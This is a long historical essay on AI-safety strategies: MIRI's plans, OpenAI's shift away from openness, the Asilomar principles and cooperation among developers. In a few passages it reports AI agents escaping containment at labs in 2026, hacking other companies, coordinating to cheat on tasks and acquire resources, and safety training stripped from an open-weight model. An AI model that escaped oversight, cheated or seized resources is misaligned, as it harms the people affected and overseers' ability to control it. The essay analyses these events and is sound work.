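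The other reason is that developers have been able to learn from failure. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage, because models are so expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Ryan Greenblatt, who is more worried, says the basic methods for using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI have also worked better than he expected.

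But several people who do this work think the difficult part is still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment stress tests at Anthropic, and Greenblatt both expect the serious trouble to come with systems smarter than the people overseeing them. Dario Amodei, one of the sceptics who argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, now puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer and won't do so without regulation.

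This closely resembles Yudkowsky's argument with Steinhardt about the barrel. Here, the case that the tests do not cover is an AI that can outwit its examiners. Recent progress should still be given some weight, since today's models seem to learn less crude goals than the AI in Yudkowsky's smile example.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes a position between the two camps by comparing alignment with earlier engineering projects. Making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and getting to the Moon took about 3.5 million. The essay places alignment somewhere between them, with perhaps 10–20% of the work done and too little time left to finish at the present pace. The figures are very rough because most of them came from chatbots.

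The essay is more useful when it explains what someone would have to believe to think alignment is far harder than this, as MIRI does. They would have to believe that most current safety work is useless for superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract discovery that few people, if any, are looking for. The essay doubts both claims because people in most fields reach safety by adding one precaution after another.

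MIRI has not changed its position. *The Problem* (2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien point to the summer of 2026, when AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and began hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026).

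These incidents show that present training does not reliably stop capable agents from doing harm. They also fit Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers can fail and recover. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the common complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's case cannot be falsified. Success with today's models indeed could not refute a claim about superintelligence, but it also could not confirm the optimists' view that current methods will keep working. MIRI's assumption that safety cannot be added to a trained system looks wrong, or at least much too strong, for existing systems, but it remains unresolved for AI smarter than its overseers.

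### Whether it was a bad plan even in 2013

MIRI gave up because its research failed, which nobody could have known in 2013. Wei Dai thinks people could have rejected the plan without that knowledge. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai gave five arguments that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy:

1. MIRI would have relied on its own new or controversial answers in moral philosophy.
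2. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden flaw. If it was careful it would not switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and if it switched the AI on anyway it was reckless.
3. At some point a small group would have held the power to transform or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to act without their consent.
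5. The plan predictably inspired others to join the race.

Dai preferred to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could work on the problem once they grew up.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that he had always understood MIRI's pitch to be that this was a very bad plan and every other plan was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults does not refute that argument. Byrnes thinks that superintelligence requires good ideas more than computing power, so somebody will eventually build it. A large international project would still have to improvise its philosophy, miss hidden flaws, and put a few people within reach of enormous power. It would probably also endanger many people who had not agreed to it, because if it waited for everyone's consent, somebody else would build superintelligence first.

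He was no more hopeful about breeding geniuses. Those alive today have, in his view, done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a larger supply would probably bring the same outcome sooner. (He described his comments as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.)

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether MIRI ever had such a plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. As he understood it, they wanted to make technical progress, build up a public research field and help the people who would make the big decisions think more clearly. He acknowledged that he knew much less about the years of private research.

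Other participants cited evidence against Habryka's view, including Yudkowsky's 2011 video. One recalled conversations at MIRI about pivotal acts such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. When this participant suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, they were told the act had to be much bigger. Habryka is probably right about the daily work, and about the years after 2013 in particular. But one participant who reread the old debates became more convinced that people had argued for building Friendly AI.

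Anyone could have derived Dai's points about philosophy, hidden flaws, power and consent from MIRI's own description of its plan, without hindsight, and Dai had pressed the one about philosophy at the time. The danger of attracting rivals was also foreseeable, though judging whether it came about requires later history. Later events matter more for Byrnes's reply, because it depends on how easily someone else could build the AI. In 2013 it was reasonable to fear a breakthrough by a few people with ordinary computers. Since then the leading models have required so much capital that only a few companies can compete, and a few large companies are easier to slow down than an unknown number of small groups.

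Dai's arguments therefore show that the plan was dangerous given what was known at the time, but not that MIRI had a better one available. Whether it did depends on whether anyone could have delayed AI instead. MIRI had thought the obstacles to an international halt so obvious that it put more hope in a technical solution, and it had spoken mostly to technical audiences. When it began addressing the wider public in 2023, it found people more receptive than it had expected. But they might have been harder to convince before they had used chatbots.

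## OpenAI's founding plan to make AI open

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote in the email, which is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, run through some sort of non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world.

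Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI lab, the year before. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* shows how much OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", and two colleagues wrote that he worried its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship.

### The plan of December 2015

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) said that having no financial obligations would let it concentrate on doing good. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

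The founders worried about power as well as accidents, because a company could solve alignment perfectly and still use its AI to dominate everyone else. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that everyone would be able to use it, instead of "just Google". The interviewer, Steven Levy, asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise restrain an occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

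The plan's best feature was that nobody had to trust OpenAI for long. A laboratory that gives away its discoveries cannot easily use them to rule anyone, whatever its leaders turn out to want. Publishing also helped OpenAI recruit, since the best researchers wanted their work to be seen.

The founders did make safety a condition of distributing AI widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted their text on the day of the launch, and it said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording. The copy on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". The change may be old, because the Slate Star Codex essay, published six days after the launch, already quotes the shorter version.

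Some early critics thought the plan left out too much. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), asked who would decide what counted as a good outcome for all and doubted that removing the profit motive would be enough. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence welcomed the venture but argued in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* that open algorithms were only a first step, because modern AI learns from data.

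### Alexander's objection

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander thought the plan might be disastrous. He imagined a group in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week several people make mistakes while building the bomb, each of which blows up half the world.

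He described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and get far enough ahead. If he then publishes what he has learned, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing.

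Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he thought a hard takeoff was a real possibility, and that Altman and Musk assumed a superintelligence could be controlled when they talked about who would "use" it. They also feared that a company could use AI to become too powerful. Alexander argued that if this happened slowly, the government could regulate the company or break it up. He thought a company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond, in which case giving the research to everyone would be reckless.

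This argument depends on a government noticing the danger and being willing to act. Alexander treated the alternative lightly, saying he could live with Google taking over the world if the other possibility was human extinction. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction would have more reason to side with the founders.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against large secret AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to require large-scale computing resources. If he was right, Dr. Amoral would need those resources as well as the download.

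### Bostrom on how openness tightens a race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the fullest early treatment of the question. Bostrom expected more openness to be good in the near term, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. He judged its long-term value by how it would affect two problems, alignment and getting the people who control AI to use it for the common good.

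Openness makes the first problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. Developers who share the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can stop to build it and still be first, but one with a month's lead can't. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if safety measures make an AI slower.

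On the second problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. He used a simple model to show that openness helps small groups when ideas are scarce. In the model, an AI requires three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one within some period. A team of ten then has about a 65% chance of finding each, so it is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have already published two of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. When computing power is scarce instead, openness helps whoever can afford the most computers.

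Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same published code may produce AIs with the same flaw. Even if the AIs did balance one another, people might not benefit. Competition among humans did little for the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

He favoured some kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, and he thought outside researchers might notice dangers that a project's own staff had explained away. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves.

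A project could avoid most of the drawbacks of openness by publishing freely while AI was weak and stopping when it became dangerous. Bostrom's most telling point against OpenAI was that a project that keeps this option has not really committed itself to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was a main attraction of openness.

### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's leaders had already privately agreed to keep that option. Someone had sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, answered it in an email to the other leaders. In the main passage, quoted by Willison (2024), Sutskever accepted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that it would make sense to become less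 open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup", according to Fortune (2024).

This was a reasonable answer to Alexander, but letting OpenAI decide later what to share removed the best feature of the public plan, which was that no one would have to trust OpenAI.

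OpenAI made part of this public in its April 2018 Charter, which said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety and policy research would matter more. The Charter also promised to help a rival that got close to AGI first.

The first well-known case came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By that time two graduate students from Brown University had trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 of computing. The staged release gave others some months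 to study the risks, but it could not have kept the model from anyone with a modest budget.

OpenAI took a much larger step away from openness with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report described how well the model performed but left out its size, training data, computing power and training method, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". Being a non-profit was supposed to free OpenAI from that kind of competitive pressure. Sutskever told *The Verge* that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

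Less than two years later his former colleagues were moving towards openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, with open weights, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, but did not release the training data. It has not released the weights of its best models. In December 2026 people can use GPT-6.2 Astra only through services run by OpenAI or its partners.

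### The board crisis of 2023

As OpenAI published less, its claim to serve everyone depended more on its non-profit board. By 2023 investors had put billions of dollars into a for-profit subsidiary, but the board still controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission rather than to the investors.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, lost their seats.

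The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not enforce its decision. It depended on employees who could work elsewhere, many of whom owned a stake in the company and were about to sell shares at a high price. According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That may have been true, but a board that can enforce its decisions only by destroying the company has little influence over how it is run day to day.

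The crisis was a poor test of non-profit control, though. The directors hardly explained themselves, so the staff had little reason to side with them. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. A board with clear evidence of danger might have kept more support. Still, the episode gives little reason to expect such a board to prevail if the staff and the investors both opposed it.

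### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court in August. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes the three-week trial in Oakland. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk was suing because he could not control it.

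On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports the jury's finding that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the federal case. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. The Daily Journal notes that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to end the case over timing, because the dates were a question of fact for the jury. The jury's role was only advisory, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

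The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

We learn more about the founding from the documents that came out around the dispute than from the verdict. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI has since published that the non-profit structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. He later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, saying this was its only hope of competing with Google. These emails make it hard to believe that Musk thought non-profit status was essential, but they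 do not excuse how OpenAI's leaders treated the public, who had read the announcement but not the emails.

### Paying for frontier research

The assumption that a non-profit could pay for frontier research failed within about two years. In its account of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $1 billion figure had been Musk's idea. By 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars a year, because progress depended so heavily on computing power. They set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and at first capped investors' returns. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

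The founders could have seen in 2015 that this assumption was vulnerable, since their main competitor belonged to one of the richest companies in the world and one of their co-chairs doubted the structure. It is less clear that they could have foreseen the scale. Non-profits can still do useful open research. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes language models together with their training data and code, though its models are well behind the frontier.

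### Who has open models now

Open models are now common, but mostly because of companies other than OpenAI. Meta began releasing them in 2023, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI then took the lead. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

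These companies have commercial reasons to be open. Bostrom pointed out in 2016 that a firm can profit from giving software away if it sells something people need to use with it. Amazon, for example, rents out the computers on which its customers run open models. Such companies can stop releasing models when it is no longer profitable, as OpenAI did, but they cannot take back the ones they have already released.

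Open weights have made AI more widely used. A hospital or a small government can run a good model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep it even if the developer goes bankrupt or disapproves. Competition from free models also holds down prices. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's open-weight model Ergo cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Opus.

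Open models have done much less to spread the power to build the best AI. The best ones are some months behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and those months matter more now that AI is speeding up its own development. People also need hardware to use open weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has, and training a new one costs vastly more than running it. In Bostrom's model, openness favours those with the most computers if computing power becomes scarce, and that is roughly what has happened so far. The founders feared that a single company would have no serious rival. That has not happened, but competition between a few rich companies explains this at least as well as openness does.

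### Whether openness has been safe

Publishing AI research and weights has not led to anything like the catastrophe Alexander described. One reason is that Hibbard was right about computing power. To build one of the most capable systems, someone who has read the paper must still find the money to train a model. Another is that AI has improved gradually, so no single publication has given anyone an overwhelming advantage.

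But openness has also changed since 2015 in a way that makes Alexander's argument more relevant. OpenAI's announcement promised papers, code and patents, and anyone using those would still have to pay to train a model. Companies now release the weights of trained models, which gives Dr. Amoral a working system whose safeguards he can remove. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed that they could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200.

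OpenAI took this into account before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk. This test is a sensible way to decide about one model at a time. It implies that openness is safe only below some level of capability, which is close to what Sutskever wrote in January 2016. A developer that applies the test honestly will eventually have to stop releasing its best models, and the test does not bind any other company.

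The founders' hope that many good AIs would contain a bad one remains untested, because no AI has yet been powerful enough to need such containment. Defenders already use AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. This somewhat supports Altman's answer to Levy for software, where a defender can patch a flaw within days. It supports his answer less for biology, where an attacker might need to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

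## The Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar principles

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended a conference in Puerto Rico with the founders of DeepMind eleven months before they helped launch OpenAI to rival it. The host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014 to reduce large risks from technology. FLI wanted leading researchers to agree publicly on what AI should be for while they could still do so without giving anything up.

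If respected scientists said together that safety mattered, a young researcher could work on it without looking like a crank, and funders would have a field to pay for. When competition became fierce, a company that skipped a safety test would be breaking a rule its own leaders had signed, and its rivals could point this out. The plan required far fewer resources than MIRI's or OpenAI's, because nobody had to build anything first. But it assumed that a public promise would still matter once competition made it hard to keep.

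### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) helped organise it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no reporters, and participants could not repeat a speaker's words without permission. The sessions covered jobs, law, and how and when people might create human-level AI. In one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Musk and Nick Bostrom gave talks and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Legg.

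An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks, the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them DeepMind's founders and the president of the main American association for AI research. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The research agenda published with the letter covered economics, law, philosophy and computer security as well as AI. FLI saw this breadth as a significant expansion of a field that had so far developed its techniques without regard to their purpose.

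Musk then promised $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted by Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. In July FLI chose 37 teams, including one at MIRI, from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years and kept the programme's other $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. Three projects were about how AI could learn people's preferences by watching them. Others dealt with human control of AI-driven weapons and with how an AI should behave in situations its designers had not anticipated.

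Musk gave about $6 million of the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It also noted that finalists heard they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and that some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind all of today's leading models.

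### Drafting the principles

FLI held a larger sequel in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Beforehand, FLI staff collected the views in existing reports on AI, condensed them into a list of principles, and revised the list after surveying people who planned to attend. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017).

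Hassabis signed the principles, as did Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, and Jeff Dean of Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. Research leaders at Facebook and Apple endorsed them too. In August 2018 the California legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in a resolution that created no enforceable rules. The principles ask developers not to race, but the resolution's sponsor, Kevin Kiley, said it would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

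A 90% rule favours wording that hardly anyone objects to. The fifth principle, on race avoidance, reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify the standards or what happens to a team that ignores them. None of the other 22 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has a penalty or a deadline either. Still, seven of them relate closely enough to later events that a reader can try to judge how they held up.

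### How seven principles fared

Developers have broken the principle on race avoidance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to set danger levels, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long campaigned on these risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the reviewers' grades with care, but there is less reason to doubt this finding, which can be checked against the companies' published safety policies. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the two companies cared more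 about beating each other than about safety.

Many people inside the companies would like the race to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. They wanted a restraint that, unlike the fifth principle, would also bind their rivals.

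The principle on research culture calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among developers. Developers have followed it to a small extent. Several companies publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. But OpenAI had stopped explaining how it built its best models by 2023, and its founders had little trust left in one another by the time Musk took the others to court. The principle states only that such a culture "should be fostered", so a company could claim to be fostering it whatever the result.

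The eighteenth principle is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, said in 2017 that one was already happening. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating legal limits, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unclear (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames opposition from Russia and the United States. So this principle has failed, mainly because of governments that had never signed it.

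The companies' record on weapons is mixed. According to FLI's index, several that once banned military uses reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic was one of them, but in February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in armed drones that select and kill targets without human input. The government cut ties, and Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, according to PoweredByAI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026).

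The principle on recursive self-improvement requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI designed to improve itself rapidly. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Anthropic could argue that the principle does not cover Claude because it was designed as a general-purpose model. If the principle applies, developers have probably broken it. They test how well their models can do AI research, but their measures were not strict enough to prevent the escapes of summer 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

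The principle of capability caution has held up best. The signatories agreed to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, still feared that talk of superhuman AI would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using ordinary AI. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, compared the principle to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case and lose little if they are wrong. Anyone who assumed a low limit in 2017 would have been badly surprised by models that finish a week's worth of skilled work. The laboratories could easily keep this principle, though, because they were already betting that there was no such limit.

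The principle on shared prosperity states that the wealth AI creates should be "shared broadly" but doesn't specify how broadly, by when or at whose expense, so nobody could break it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the principle was central to safety because he expected more people to misuse AI in a very unequal world. The Windfall Clause was a later attempt to supply the missing numbers.

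The last principle, on the common good, has the same defect. It says superintelligence should be developed only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, and any developer can claim to be doing that. In 2025 FLI set more testable conditions when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed that statement. Companies trying to build superintelligence today do not meet those conditions, but the ones that signed the principles in 2017 had not agreed to them.

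### What the meetings changed

Safety research did become a respectable field, with far more people than the handful MIRI counted in 2014. The meetings contributed to this. FLI's grant programme was the first explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into the subject, and Kumar writes that the researchers' agreement persuaded Musk to fund it.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Musk had spoken at Puerto Rico about an intelligence explosion, so he already cared about the subject before he saw who signed the letter. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects, though not clearly most, would have found money elsewhere. The $7 million was also small compared with later funding. The meetings probably made the field grow sooner, perhaps by a few years, but most of its present size is better explained by AI becoming powerful enough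 to worry people.

The meetings did not restrain competition between the signatories. Musk and Hassabis both went to Puerto Rico and signed both documents, yet Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Hassabis's company before the end of 2015. This did not contradict what they had signed, because each man could sincerely believe that AI should benefit everyone and that the other should not build it.

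Participants could see the difficulty at the time. In 2017 Musk said that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who races "will crush you" if you don't. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes him along with Susan Craw, an AI professor who doubted that the principle could be enforced except through people accepting it. The philosopher Patrick Lin answered that a cooperative culture had to come first. His argument is a fair case for writing the principles down. But given what people knew in 2017, it was not reasonable to rely on them, and FLI had published no fallback plan for what to do if the signatories kept racing.

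FLI tested the shared norm most directly on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they and outside experts could agree on safety protocols. It cited the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Fortune (2023) remarked that the statement "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether".

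### The comparison with 1975

FLI's choice of Asilomar recalled an earlier meeting there. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists called for a halt to experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until people understood the hazards better. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to decide how the work could safely resume. They recommended physical barriers and other means of containing the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

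The main scholarly criticism of the AI principles is that FLI copied the faults of this model. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the 1975 and 2017 meetings both let the people developing a technology decide which of its risks counted, while the public could only react. FLI invited the participants in 2017, and well-known critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. Blue and Hogan consider the AI meeting worse because publicly funded scientists led the 1975 one, whereas many of those behind the 2017 one had a financial interest in AI. They also think talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

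Berg defended the 1975 meeting, saying that experts had kept to plausible risks they could do something about. Laboratories became safer, and scientists avoided stricter regulation. But he warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach. Participants at an anniversary meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, had already concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made the old model unsuitable. FLI defends expert meetings more modestly, saying that they improve common understanding. CSER (2017), whose founders took part in the AI conference, called the Puerto Rico meeting a "landmark".

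The critics are right about the guest list, but their complaint about distant risks looks weaker now that models have broken out of their test environments. Several of the principles also dealt with immediate concerns, such as privacy and the use of AI in courts. A more varied group might have written better principles, but companies would probably have raced just as much. It mattered more that, by the 1975 meeting, scientists had already stopped the experiments and a funder could make the new rules a condition of its money. In 2017 nobody had stopped AI research, and no funder had similar power over Google.

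FLI has since moved towards the critics' view of self-regulation. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

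## Proposals of 2018 to 2020 for cooperation among developers

The Asilomar principle on race avoidance asked developers to cooperate on safety, but gave no reason to think they would. Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers, many of them at OpenAI, tried to work out what could make cooperation in a company's interest. The researchers expected companies to keep competing over products and research, but wanted them to stop competing over how little they could spend on safety.

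### What it would take for two rivals to hold back

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that race dynamics could push AI companies to cut corners more than drug companies do. Drug companies would also profit from getting to market sooner, yet they don't race to release untested drugs. The paper attributed this to regulators, courts and customers, who make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Askell and her colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI, because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a developer can move to a country with laxer rules.

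Askell and colleagues treated this as a game between two companies, A and B. They used letters for the payoffs, but the table uses invented numbers to make the argument easier to follow. "Holding back" means doing an acceptable amount of safety work even if it delays a release. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A cuts corners | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

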